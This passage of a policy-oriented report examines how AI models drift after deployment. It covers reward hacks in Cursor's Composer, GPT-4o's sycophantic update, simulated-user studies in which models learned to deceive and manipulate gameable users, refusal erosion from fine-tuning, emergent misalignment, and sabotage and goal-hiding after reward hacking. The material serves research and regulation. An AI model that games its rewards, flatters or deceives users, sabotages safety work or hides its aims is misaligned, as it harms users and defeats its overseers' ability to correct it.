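The research team describes the gains as "compounding". The second gain is larger than the first on CursorBench (17.1 points versus 6.2) and Terminal-Bench (13.8 versus 7.9), but slightly smaller on SWE-bench Multilingual (7.8 versus 9.0). Two gains are too few to establish a trend. The team attributes Composer 2's improvement to further training on code and large-scale reinforcement learning in simulated sessions, starting from the open model Kimi K2.5. The scores reflect the changes Cursor's engineers made to their methods between releases and don't isolate any contribution from live users.

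Outside tests have the same limitation. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* cites independent measurements of Composer 2.5, including an average of 6.7 minutes per task, but these are measurements of a named release. An outside tester would need access to the checkpoints from before and after live learning to measure its effect.

### Two loopholes in the reward

Both of the reward hacks that Jackson and colleagues report came from a gap in how Cursor scored Composer's work.

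Composer acts through tool calls, which are structured instructions to do things like read a file or run a command. An invalid call does nothing. Cursor originally threw out any training example that contained an invalid call, so a failed attempt at a hard task counted against the model but an invalid call didn't. Suppose that success scores 1, failure scores −1, and Composer has a 30% chance of completing a task. An honest attempt scores −0.4 on average, while an invalid call scores 0. Each update made honest attempts at such tasks less likely and didn't penalise invalid calls, so invalid calls became more likely. Jackson and colleagues write that Composer began to make them deliberately on tasks it would probably fail. The engineers fixed this by counting invalid calls as negative examples. Jackson and colleagues don't explain how the engineers discovered the problem.

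The other hack was less obvious because Cursor wants Composer to ask clarifying questions when a request is ambiguous. Part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made, and it received no penalty for code it didn't write, so asking a question was a safe way to put off a risky edit. The reward did not discourage it from asking too many questions. The share of responses with edits would have fallen steeply if nobody had intervened. Engineers noticed the change through monitoring and modified the reward until editing stabilised.

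Tab's reward is similar in that showing no suggestion earns zero. This is deliberate, because it is often best to show nothing while someone is typing. But a programmer who asks an agent to fix a bug wants it fixed, so the product can become useless if the agent can avoid all penalties without fixing it.

Both hacks changed what Composer tended to do rather than what it could do, but they are weak evidence of goal drift. Cursor dealt with each one by changing the specific scoring rule that had led to it. Nothing in the account suggests that Composer had acquired a wider aim of avoiding work, or that the habits appeared outside the situations where they earned reward.

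### Would users notice?

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a bigger risk with live users but also more likely to be caught. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, but real users want their work done and are less forgiving, so each attempted hack "essentially becomes a bug report".

This argument has some merit. Cassano says models sometimes recognise a simulated environment and try tricks there that they don't use in production. Training in real sessions removes the difference between the two settings. A user whose request ends in a broken tool call also has an obvious reason to complain.

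But the two hacks are poor evidence for the claim. The engineers caught the excess of questions by monitoring, and the post mentions no user complaints in either case. Engineers can also catch hacks in simulations, where there are no users to complain. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, from May 2026, describes hacks on synthetic tasks in which the model had to rebuild a feature that had been deleted from a program. In one case the model found a leftover cache file and used it to work out what a missing function looked like. In another it decompiled Java bytecode, the machine-oriented form of a program, to reconstruct an outside company's programming interface. The engineers found both hacks with AI-based monitoring tools.

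The argument also holds only if the reward captures what users want, a condition Jackson and colleagues state themselves. In a reward hack, it doesn't. Users will help to expose a hack that annoys them, but some hacks would please them. Suppose a programmer asks Composer to get a failing test to pass, and it weakens the test instead of repairing the program. The programmer sees the test pass, is satisfied, and leaves the edit in the code. This would count as a success on all of Cursor's published measures. In 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4o learned, partly from user ratings, to flatter users, a fault that many people liked.

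Other faults would go unnoticed. Composer usually receives feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. If it writes working code that contains a security hole, the programmer may accept it within that hour, and someone may discover the hole a year later, when more than a thousand further updates could have followed. Longer tasks may help a little, since Jackson and colleagues expect users to judge a finished piece of work instead of a single edit, but users can still miss a vulnerability in a finished program.

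Refusals are a harder problem, because a user whose request Composer declines may well send a dissatisfied follow-up, and the published account describes no way to tell this complaint from one about bad code. If the reward treats both alike, it favours refusal erosion, as in the CodeBot example. Cursor has reported no such change in Composer, and the weakened test and the security hole are hypothetical too. User behaviour would give little warning of such failures, so a developer would have to look for them separately.

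### What the tests before each update cover

Jackson and colleagues name only CursorBench among the suites that a live checkpoint must pass. According to Jain, it measures whether solutions are correct, the quality of the code, efficiency and how the agent interacts with its user. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* lists further tests that Cursor uses alongside it:

- how the model handles ambiguous requests;
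- whether it follows instructions and project rules;
- whether it leaves code alone when a user has only asked a question;
- the quality of its code and comments;
- how it copes with interruptions and feedback in the middle of a task.

Some of these are relevant to safety, because an agent that edits files without permission or carries on after its user has told it to stop is harder to control. But the main text of the report lists no test of whether the model refuses dangerous requests, writes secure code or can now attack computer systems. Cursor may run such tests privately. The published evidence indicates that the gate checks whether each checkpoint is still a good programming assistant, but it gives outsiders almost no information about whether the checkpoint is still safe.

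Ordinary coding benchmarks can reward a loss of caution. In the report's Terminal-Bench results, OpenAI's safety filters refused five tasks for GPT-5.4 and three for GPT-5.3 Codex, and the research team scored each refusal as zero. This scoring is reasonable for comparing coding ability, but if a developer used it to decide whether to release an update, a model that had stopped refusing tasks would seem to have improved.

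Cursor also compares versions on live traffic. Jain says this catches output that passes an automatic grader but "feels worse" to a developer. These comparisons can't replace the gate, because people have to use a model before anyone can measure their reactions. They also depend on developers noticing the fault, so they can't do much about unsafe code that feels fine. Small losses that each pass as insignificant could accumulate over many updates.

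This case therefore shows most clearly the hazard of unassessed models. At one update every five hours, a product could go through more than 30 checkpoints in a week under the same name. Cursor tests each one for some purposes, but an outside safety assessment made on Monday would describe weights that most users were no longer using on Tuesday.

A full ban on post-deployment learning would have prevented the two live hacks, but not the similar ones in Composer 2.5's simulated training. From what Cursor has reported, the live hacks made Composer less useful but not dangerous. Mandatory tests of refusals and security would address the gap in the gate more directly, provided they were quick. Because the method needs fresh data from each new checkpoint, a two-week assessment before every release would cut the possible number of updates from about 1,750 a year to about 26. Automated tests at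 every update, with a longer assessment when drift exceeded a set bound, would interfere much less.

### What Cursor has said about later models

The announcement of Composer 2.5 doesn't mention learning from live users, and neither does Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5*, from July 2026. Cursor and SpaceXAI did train Grok 4.5 on trillions of tokens of Cursor data, including interactions between developers and agents, but they did so before its release.

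According to a footnote in the same announcement, an old copy of Cursor's codebase had accidentally entered Grok 4.5's training data, giving the model an advantage on CursorBench. Cursor couldn't tell how large the advantage was, so it left the result out and removed the data for future models. This happened with a new version, not a live update, but a gate is vulnerable to the same problem if training data contain material from its tests.

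Safety is more prominent in the later announcements. Grok 4.5 came with new safeguards for its cybersecurity abilities. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.6*, from August, claims that the company ran its widest set of pre-deployment tests, covering capabilities and safeguards, followed by extensive third-party testing. It gives no results and doesn't say whether the tests would run again if the weights changed after release.

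It is unclear whether Composer still learns from its users. In July Cursor promised to keep offering Composer 2.5 and to release more models of that size. By early November the model menu on Cursor's home page, *AI Coding Agent for Building Ambitious Software*, listed Grok but not Composer. Cursor may have withdrawn the model or only stopped advertising it.

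## The GPT-4o update of April 2025, which learned to flatter users

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model that then powered ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users. AI researchers call this fault sycophancy, which Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes as the single-minded pursuit of human approval. The update had learned partly from users' ratings, much as CodeBot would, but OpenAI tested it before releasing it. We can therefore ask whether training on user approval is dangerous separately from whether continuous updates are.

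### What OpenAI changed in training

Most of the public evidence comes from two accounts by OpenAI. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published in late April, attributes the flattery to too much focus on short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published on 2 May 2025, gives more technical detail. Neither measures how much more sycophantic the model had become.

OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since the model's launch in May 2024. For such an update, engineers test many small training changes separately, combine them and evaluate the resulting model. The model first learns to imitate ideal responses written by people or other models, then goes through reinforcement learning with several reward signals. These reflect whether an answer is correct and safe, whether users like it, and whether it fits the Model Spec, OpenAI's public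 description of how its models should behave.

The April update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data. One added a reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback probably made the shift toward sycophancy larger.

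This diagnosis is plausible but tentative. OpenAI has not published a comparison with a model trained the same way without the new signal, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the flattery came from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In its first account, OpenAI also describes such ratings as part of how it normally shapes its models. The April update changed how much influence they had.

### How approval changes a disposition without adding ability

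Suppose a user shows ChatGPT a weak business plan. The model can already write a candid assessment or a flattering one, and it chooses between them with some probability. Let $p$ be the probability of flattery, set by an adjustable number $\theta$ through $p = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$. If the flattering answer earns a reward of $r_F$ and the candid one earns $r_C$, the average reward is $J = p\,r_F + (1-p)\,r_C$, and its slope is

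$$\frac{dJ}{d\theta} = p(1-p)(r_F - r_C).$$

Training moves $\theta$ in the direction that raises $J$. If flattery earns even slightly more than candour, every step makes flattery more likely.

The relative weight of the reward signals determines which answer gets the higher total reward. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the main signal scores the candid answer 0.3 higher and the thumbs signal scores the flattering answer 0.5 higher. If the main signal has 80% of the weight and the thumbs signal 20%, the candid answer leads by $0.24 - 0.10 = 0.14$. If the split is 60 to 40, the flattering answer leads by $0.20 - 0.18 = 0.02$. A moderate change in the weights has reversed the direction of training, even though the scores from each signal are the same.

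The shift also reinforces itself for a while. When flattery is rare, the model seldom produces an example for the training to reward, so $p$ rises slowly. It rises fastest near one half and levels off as it approaches 1. The model gains no skill in the process, because it could already write compliments before the first step and only learns to write them more often.

Users also approve advice before they can tell whether it was good, just as a programmer may accept Composer's code long before anyone finds a security hole in it. After the episode, OpenAI promised to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction, which is harder to measure.

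### The tests that the update passed

Before the release, OpenAI ran offline tests, which use fixed sets of prompts, on subjects such as mathematics, coding, chat performance and personality. The results generally looked good. In an A/B test, the small number of users who received the new model seemed to like it. Safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered direct harm by malicious users, along with some high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health.

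None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, although OpenAI already knew of the risk. Its Model Spec explicitly discourages flattery, and people at the company had been discussing sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time. Researchers there were also studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the release process.

The best warning came from experienced staff, who talk to each new model before launch in what OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks". They didn't identify sycophancy as a problem, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style, but a few said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had to choose between these impressions and favourable test results. It released the model, and later called this the wrong decision.

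OpenAI's A/B tests measure, among other things, thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, which the update had just been trained to improve. A model that has learned to please its raters should do well when more people rate it, so agreement between the training reward and the A/B test was weak evidence that the model had improved.

### How the fault came to light

OpenAI began the rollout on 24 April and completed it the next day. It had expected the update to be subtle and made no special announcement. Users soon complained, and the reaction was large enough that by 30 April Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, had heard from several journalists looking into it.

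Besides flattering users, some replies validated their doubts, fuelled their anger or encouraged impulsive decisions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes a test, reported by Bloomberg, in which someone pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations, and ChatGPT replied with lines celebrating hunger.

By Sunday OpenAI had concluded from early usage, user feedback and internal signals that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation, which eased much of the problem without changing the weights. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours. The fault was therefore live for four or five days in a product that 500 million people used each week.

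Of the three hazards, the episode comes closest to goal drift. The model became more sycophantic across many kinds of conversation, which is a broader change than Composer's needless questions or invalid tool calls. OpenAI's own training moved the model away from the behaviour the company wanted. Nothing suggests a capability jump. OpenAI did test the updated model before releasing it, but an outsider relying on a March assessment of "GPT-4o" would have been reading about different weights.

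The episode also complicates Cursor's argument that real users expose reward hacking. Users exposed the flattery within days, but the A/B test had just shown that users liked it. Average ratings can rise even when a minority of users sees a serious fault.

### An experiment with simulated users

Five months earlier, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, had shown how extreme the effects of this kind of training could be. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that its developer had already trained to be safe, in repeated rounds. In each round, the latest model talked to simulated users, played by other language models, who gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers then updated the weights with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, which needs only these simple ratings, and began the next round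 with the new model. Composer's live cycle follows the same basic steps.

The experiment used 128,000 opening prompts in four kinds of conversation.

| Conversation | What earned approval | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| A user confides a wish to do something harmful, such as taking drugs | Support for the wish | To encourage it |
| A user asks for a booking, but the booking tool fails out of sight | Not mentioning the error | To claim success, or talk the user out of booking |
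| A user is unsure whether to try something harmful | A good experience soon afterwards | To leave out the drawbacks |
| A user asks about politics | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training continued. The same happened with Google's Gemma-2 models of up to 27 billion parameters.

In these first experiments, every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour. In the therapy-style conversations, Williams and colleagues made as few as 2% of users "gameable", meaning that harmful replies could win their approval. The other users gave the same replies worse ratings. Each user had a short background, which for gameable users suggested that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to encourage harmful wishes in these users and give everyone else appropriate advice, which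 earns the most reward because each group gets the answer it rates highly. It learned the same distinction when the backgrounds didn't describe anyone as gullible.

The experiment shows that a group as small as 2% of users can shape what a model learns. The experimenters chose that figure, so it is not an estimate of how many real people are susceptible. At ChatGPT's size in April 2025, 2% of weekly users would have been 10 million people.

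Public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity mostly failed to detect the change. The harmful models often scored about the same as the original, and when only 2% of users were gameable, the difference disappeared. Mixing ordinary safety training into each round improved the benchmark scores but did little to reduce the harm, even when it made up as much as 75% of the data. Using a second AI model to remove harmful conversations before training helped in some cases. In the booking conversations, it stopped the model from lying about a failed booking, but the model learned instead to discourage people from booking at all, for example by mentioning the weather at their destination.

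It is less clear whether the models had acquired a new goal. The harmful habits often carried over to other kinds of conversation, which suggests the models had learned more than separate tricks. When the experimenters let one model write out its reasoning before replying, it nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the user, and sometimes openly favoured deceiving the user for that purpose. But a model's written reasoning may not reflect the process that produces its answer, and Williams and colleagues draw no firm conclusion about intent.

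The main limitation is that no real person took part. The experimenters decided what the simulated users would reward, and they admit that the conversations about trying something harmful were unrealistic. They cite a concurrent study by Wen and colleagues that used human annotators. In that study, training on feedback led models to mislead people about factual and coding questions, where less was at stake.

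The GPT-4o episode adds support from a real product, since a new signal from users preceded a large rise in sycophancy. It doesn't confirm the finding about targeting. The flattery OpenAI described was widespread, which is probably why people noticed it so quickly. If a model flattered only the most dependent 2% of users, complaints would be rarer, and the people affected might be the least likely to complain. Memory could make such targeting easier by giving the model a profile of each user. OpenAI has seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but has no evidence of a general increase.

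### Goblins and the spread of a rewarded habit

A later OpenAI case involved no harm, and the reward did not include user ratings. OpenAI had used a dedicated reward to train its models to adopt the "Nerdy" personality that ChatGPT used to offer. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains that this reward tended to favour metaphors about goblins and gremlins. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, answers containing these words scored higher than other answers to the same problem.

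The company first saw the pattern in November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, when use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175%. Staff didn't consider this alarming. Goblins became even more common after GPT-5.4, and a second investigation found that the Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, so goblins came up about 78 times as often per response there as in the rest of ChatGPT.

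During training, mentions of goblins also grew by nearly the same proportion in answers written without the Nerdy instructions, although the reward applied only to answers written with them. OpenAI found a loop between stages of training. Rewards led the model to mention goblins more often, some of its answers became examples for supervised training, and this made the next model more inclined to mention goblins. Pacchiardi and colleagues call this kind of spread "propensity cross-contamination" and group it with emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model misbehave more broadly.

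The goblins spread to answers that the Nerdy reward did not cover, while the harmful advice in the simulated therapy conversations remained limited to the users who rewarded it. This may be because most simulated users rated harmful advice poorly, so training pushed the model to treat users differently. The Nerdy reward did nothing to discourage goblins in other answers.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had already started training by then, and it mentioned goblins even more often than GPT-5.4, although it never had that personality. The habit had lasted for months and across several releases, though no model's weights changed while people used it.

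### Tay, and what it may not have learned

The evidence that users corrupted Microsoft's Tay, the best-known case of this kind, is weaker. Microsoft released the chatbot on Twitter in March 2016 and took it offline within a day, after it posted racist and sexist messages. In a statement quoted by Ingram (2016), the company attributed the inappropriate responses to learning. However, users had discovered that Tay would repeat whatever followed the words "repeat after me", and this accounts for many of the worst posts. An analyst on the blog Exploring Possibility Space (2016) first claimed that Tay absorbed these phrases and reused them, but withdrew the claim after finding no evidence for it. He did find one offensive reply that nobody had dictated. Smerity, in *TayAndYou*, argued that many of the notorious replies were near copies of older text in the training data, and that Tay may not have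 learned from its conversations at all. Kristian Hammond, a computer scientist, wrote in MIT Technology Review's *How to Fix Microsoft’s Offensive Chatbot Using Tips from Marvin Minsky* (2016) that Tay did reuse text from its users, but he doubted that recording and rearranging strings of words counted as learning. A lasting change in Tay's weights is therefore not well documented.

### Which rules would have stopped the flattery?

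A ban on continuous updates alone would not have stopped the April release, because OpenAI trained and tested the new version before choosing to launch it. A compulsory gate would not have helped either, because OpenAI already had one and the model passed. A drift bound would have required the company to repeat the same tests on the update.

A ban on all post-deployment learning is harder to apply to this case. It might have covered the update, because the ratings came from people using GPT-4o and OpenAI gave those same people the new weights under the same name. But Pacchiardi and colleagues don't count a developer's new versions as continual learning, and OpenAI could have released the same weights as a new model. Legislators could close this gap by forbidding any training on user data, but that would also prevent much routine development. They would also need an exception for restoring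 an earlier checkpoint, since a literal ban on changing a released model's weights would have prohibited the rollback.

A rule on which sources of reward are allowed would address the cause more directly. A ban on using thumbs ratings as a reward would have removed the signal that OpenAI suspects of amplifying the flattery. It would also have removed useful information, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. Limiting the weight of user ratings would preserve more of that information, but the safe limit depends on how strongly the other signals push the opposite way, and that changes with every update. Rewards that don't come from users can also cause problems. Paid annotators can be flattered or misled too, although it is harder for a model to tailor its answers to them because it usually has no information about the individual who will judge them. The goblins came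 from a reward that OpenAI had designed itself.

Regulators could instead restrict what counts as evidence for a release. If a developer has trained a model on user ratings, better ratings in an A/B test should not be enough to justify launching it. This rule would have discounted the result that persuaded OpenAI to go ahead. The testers' doubts would have mattered more, but OpenAI might have released the update anyway because the offline tests looked good.

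The most direct remedy is a compulsory test for sycophancy, which OpenAI decided to add after the rollback. Such a test would have had a good chance of catching a change this broad, but benchmark results from Williams and colleagues indicate that it might miss flattery aimed at a few susceptible users. The researchers suggest inspecting the model's answers to the kinds of conversation used in training. Normally only the developer can do this, so a legal requirement for independent testing would have to give evaluators access to such conversations or to a realistic substitute.

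No list of required tests would have included a check for goblins. To catch faults that nobody has thought to measure, a developer depends on people who notice that something is wrong and have the authority to act on it. OpenAI has promised to let such concerns block a launch even when its metrics look good, and to consider trial periods for volunteers. A rule could make these voluntary commitments binding. It could also require developers to keep the previous checkpoint ready to restore, which would shorten an episode like the one in April. Such a rule would help less if everyone who encountered the fault liked it.

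## Experiments on how further training changes a model's goals and refusals

A product update changes many things at once, which makes it hard to find the cause of a fault such as GPT-4o's flattery. In an experiment, researchers can train copies of the same model on different data and compare the results. Using this method, they have found that further training may make a model comply with some requests it used to refuse, and that training it on a narrow bad behavior may make it misbehave in unrelated situations.

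People sometimes cite both as evidence that a model has acquired a stable new goal. That is a much stronger claim, because the goal would have to persist for a long time, even when pursuing it earned no reward.

Most of these experiments fine-tune a model on a fixed set of examples rather than having it learn from live users. They are still relevant because both methods adjust the same weights, and many of the experiments use data as ordinary as what CodeBot would process in a working day.

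### Refusals can disappear after training on harmless data

In the best-known early study, *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned two chatbots on Alpaca and Dolly, widely used collections of everyday instructions and helpful answers. After one pass through Alpaca, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave harmful answers to 31.8% of the harmful requests in their test, up from 5.5%. For Llama-2-7b-Chat, a small open model, the rate rose from 0.3% to 16.1%. Refusals of requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning were consistently the most fragile, so a short test on other subjects could have missed much of the damage.

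Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, repeated the experiment on newer open models. They used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as released, along with two copies they had first given extra training in refusing. They then fine-tuned each one on 100 or 5,000 Alpaca examples, adjusting all the weights in some runs and using LoRA in others. LoRA uses fewer computing resources and confines the changes to a small number of directions. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that each model answered.

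| Starting model | Before | 100 examples, all weights | 100 examples, LoRA | 5,000 examples, all weights | 5,000 examples, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As released | 6.2 | 75.4 | 2.4 | 71.2 | 44.8 |
| With 256 extra safety examples | 0 | 85.7 | 24.5 | 74.8 | 58.8 |
| With about 10,000 extra safety examples | 0 | 59.6 | 11.0 | 67.6 | 31.2 |

Guo and colleagues went through only 100 examples five times in batches of 20, so they adjusted the weights just 25 times. But they made larger adjustments from smaller batches than Qi and colleagues did in their main experiment, and Qi and colleagues had already found that such settings generally make the damage worse. A developer who makes smaller adjustments from larger batches should expect lower figures than those in the table.

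The models also lost some ability. Llama's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 68.6% to 55.0% after training on the 100 examples. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, from another model family, lost less than five points on MMLU, but the share of harmful requests it answered rose from 7.3% to 63.6%. A developer who tested only the model's knowledge might have approved the update.

### What happens to the refusals

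Guo and colleagues found that filtering a harmless dataset before training on it often reduced the loss of refusals but never came close to preventing it. They were testing an earlier explanation, that a few unusual examples in the dataset happen to push the weights in the opposite direction to safety training, in which case a developer could filter them out. They used two published methods to select the 100 Alpaca examples that conflicted least with safety training. Models trained on those examples still answered more than half of the harmful requests.

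The researchers' explanation is that the damaged model still detects harmful requests, but its last layers no longer turn that detection into a refusal. To test this, they copied the activations (the numbers a network computes while processing an input) from the safe model's final layer into the damaged model as it began its answer. This restored 96.9% of the safe model's preference for opening with words of refusal over words of compliance. They also made the damaged models begin every answer with an apology. In the model with the most safety training, this cut the share of harmful answers from 59.6% to 2.1% without changing the weights.

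If the explanation is right, repair should be easy, and it was in these experiments. Ten examples of proper refusals brought harmful answers back to 0% after the 100-example training, and 50 were enough after the 5,000-example training. Qi and colleagues had less success. Even when they mixed 1,000 safety examples into the Alpaca data, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave harmful answers to 22.1% of requests. The two studies used different models and tests, and Guo and colleagues trained on refusals after the damaging training instead of during it, so it is unclear which difference mattered.

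This is refusal erosion in its plainest form, since nothing suggests that the models had begun to seek harm.

Other researchers have tried to protect refusals during training. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that even LoRA training on school mathematics problems substantially weakened the safety of two small models, and that a method designed to preserve the internal patterns behind refusal kept them much safer. In *Learning to Stay Safe*, Goel, Maji and Mazumder (2026) continuously estimate safety risk during training and use the estimate to limit how the weights change. Their models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, stayed safe and competitive at their tasks.

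LoRA restricts the directions in which weights can move, which gave good protection at 100 examples. At 5,000 examples, however, the released Llama model answered 44.8% of harmful requests because small changes had accumulated. A drift bound that only restricts the form of each update would therefore not be enough. It would need to limit the total change since the last full test, and measure that change partly by what the model now refuses, since just 25 adjustments can have a large effect.

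### Learning from rewards can do less damage

The models above learned to imitate example answers, whereas CodeBot and Composer learn from rewards. In *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, Cho, Song and colleagues (2025) argue that reinforcement learning need not weaken refusals if software can check the answers. Their method gives the model a reward of 1 for a correct solution to a mathematics or coding problem and 0 otherwise, with a penalty for moving far from the original model.

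Their argument treats an answer as following one of several possible paths, $r$. The original model takes path $r$ with probability $p_{\text{ref}}(r)$. Let $g(r)$ be the chance that the path earns the reward, $s(r)$ the chance that it is safe, and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty. The model that best balances reward against the penalty takes each path with probability

$$p^*(r) = \frac{p_{\text{ref}}(r)\,e^{g(r)/\beta}}{Z},$$

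where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Training therefore makes successful paths more common. Writing $w(r) = e^{g(r)/\beta}$, the change in average safety is

$$\mathbb{E}_{p^*}[s] - \mathbb{E}_{p_{\text{ref}}}[s] = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}_{p_{\text{ref}}}(s, w)}{\mathbb{E}_{p_{\text{ref}}}[w]}.$$

If safe paths succeed exactly as often as unsafe ones, the covariance is zero and average safety stays the same. This assumption is reasonable for a reward based on arithmetic, but not for one based on user approval. Suppose CodeBot complies with a certain risky request 5% of the time, and users approve only when it complies. The formula then gives a new compliance rate of 12.5% with $\beta = 1$, and 74% with a weaker penalty of $\beta = 0.25$.

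In practice the penalty may offer little protection. Cho and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.001 when they trained their largest model, and at that value even a tiny difference in success would outweigh the penalty at the optimum. So the refusals must survive either because the reward has little to do with safety or because training stops before the optimum.

Across five sets of harmful requests, the share of harmful answers was 3.2 percentage points lower after reinforcement learning and about 25 points higher after training by imitation. However, the imitation group consisted of two public models that other teams had trained on different data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the training method. Reinforcement learning also slightly weakened refusals in some models. On the largest test, the share of harmful answers from three models that already followed instructions rose from 14.3% to 14.9%,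 14.3% to 17.1% and 9.9% to 15.7%. The overall figure fell mainly because of two models that started from a mathematics model, which had answered 62.6% of those requests harmfully and so had few refusals to lose. The evidence suggests that training with checkable rewards damages refusals much less than some kinds of imitation do.

### When a narrow lesson spreads

Emergent misalignment is a different kind of failure, in which fine-tuning on a narrow task can make a model misaligned on unrelated ones. Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant writes code with security holes and doesn't tell the user. They then asked the model open questions unrelated to programming. About 20% of its answers to a selected set of these questions were misaligned. In some it recommended dangerous actions, and in others it claimed that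 AI should rule over people. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers.

In the control experiments, training on secure code did not make the model broadly misaligned. Neither did training on the same insecure code when the user in each example had asked for it for a class on computer security. The insecure code was identical, so the difference must lie in what the examples implied about the assistant's behaviour towards the user. The researchers also compared the insecure-code model with one fine-tuned to accept harmful requests. The second model accepted many more of these requests but gave far fewer misaligned answers to ordinary questions. A model can therefore lose its refusals without becoming broadly misaligned, and it can become broadly misaligned while keeping some of its refusals.

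Reward hacking is a more realistic source of bad lessons than deliberately training a product on 6,000 examples of sabotage. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic studied it in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025). They first trained a model on documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, such as making the program exit early with a signal that everything had passed. They then used reinforcement learning to train it on coding tasks from Anthropic's real training, choosing tasks that were open to these cheats.

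The model began to do worse on tests of quite different misbehaviour around the time it learned to cheat. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of attempts. When they asked about its goals, half of its responses included private reasoning about hiding its real aims behind a friendly answer. Ordinary safety training on chat conversations made it behave well in chat, but it still misbehaved in some agentic tasks.

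As in the experiment with insecure code, how far the misalignment spread depended heavily on how the researchers presented the act. In another version, they told the model during training that cheating was acceptable. It cheated just as much, but the wider misalignment fell by 75% to 90%.

This makes Cursor's reward hacks more serious. Cursor has reported no wider effect, but a developer who finds a hack after several updates can't assume that correcting the reward also removes whatever else the model learned from it, and tests of coding quality wouldn't reveal what remains. However, the experiment made hacking unusually likely because the researchers supplied descriptions of the cheats and chose vulnerable tasks, so its rates are not estimates for a normal product.

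### Misevolution in agents that learn from their own work

Developers choose the data for ordinary fine-tuning, but an agent that learns from its own work generates some of its training data. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) call it "misevolution" when such an agent changes in unintended and harmful ways. They looked for it in an agent's weights, memory, tools and workflow.

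To study how updating a model's weights affects safety, researchers tested models trained with Absolute-Zero, a method in which a model invents coding tasks and learns by solving them. All the models became less safe on the tests, although the training data contained nothing explicitly harmful. The researchers also ran the training themselves for 200 steps on two 7-billion-parameter models, measuring safety every ten steps. Safety declined gradually throughout, with no sudden drop. Brief safety training afterwards raised one model's share of safe answers from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its starting level.

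This result is hard to reconcile with the one from Cho and colleagues, because software can also check solutions to coding tasks. One difference is that Absolute-Zero lets the model choose its own tasks, but neither study tests whether this explains the different results.

Shao and colleagues found a more striking change in SEAgent, which learns to operate a computer by practising the steps where it recently failed. After this training, the agent carried out harmful instructions it had previously refused and clicked on phishing sites it had avoided.

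An agent can become less safe while its weights stay fixed. Shao and colleagues let a coding agent save strategies from three rounds of ordinary software repairs, then gave it requests for malicious code. With the saved strategies in its context, it refused 54.4% of the requests, compared with 99.4% before. The share of successful attacks rose from 0.6% to 20.6%, so fewer than half of the lost refusals led to a successful attack. Telling the agent to treat the saved strategies only as references raised refusals to 66.9%.

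Another of their agents handled customer service for 100 simulated rounds. Its behaviour was stable until about round 60, when it became much less safe. The logs showed that it had recently granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, after which it treated refunds as a way to earn good ratings. The researchers tested it on only ten queries at a time, so this result illustrates the problem but doesn't measure how often it occurs. They also wrote memories by hand for 40 situations in sales, service, medicine and finance. Given these memories, leading models such as Gemini-2.5-Pro chose actions that had earned good ratings in the past but harmed the user or the business in more than 60% of cases, compared with none when they had no memories.

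Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, let agents built on seven models collect experience from harmless tasks only, then tested them on harmful ones. On one web-browsing test, GPT-4o carried out 37% of harmful tasks without the experience and 51% with it, while Claude-4.5-Sonnet went from 17% to 22%. Longer prompts can weaken a model's safeguards on their own, so the researchers also replaced the experience with extra instructions of the same length. The rates were then 38% for GPT-4o and 17% for Claude-4.5-Sonnet, which shows that the content of the experience was responsible for the increases rather than the length of the prompt.

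Zhao and colleagues attribute the effect to the fact that records of completed tasks show an agent how to proceed but not when to stop. Retrieving more of these records made GPT-4o less safe, even though each one was harmless. Adding records of refusals reduced the problem but also made the agents refuse some harmless requests.

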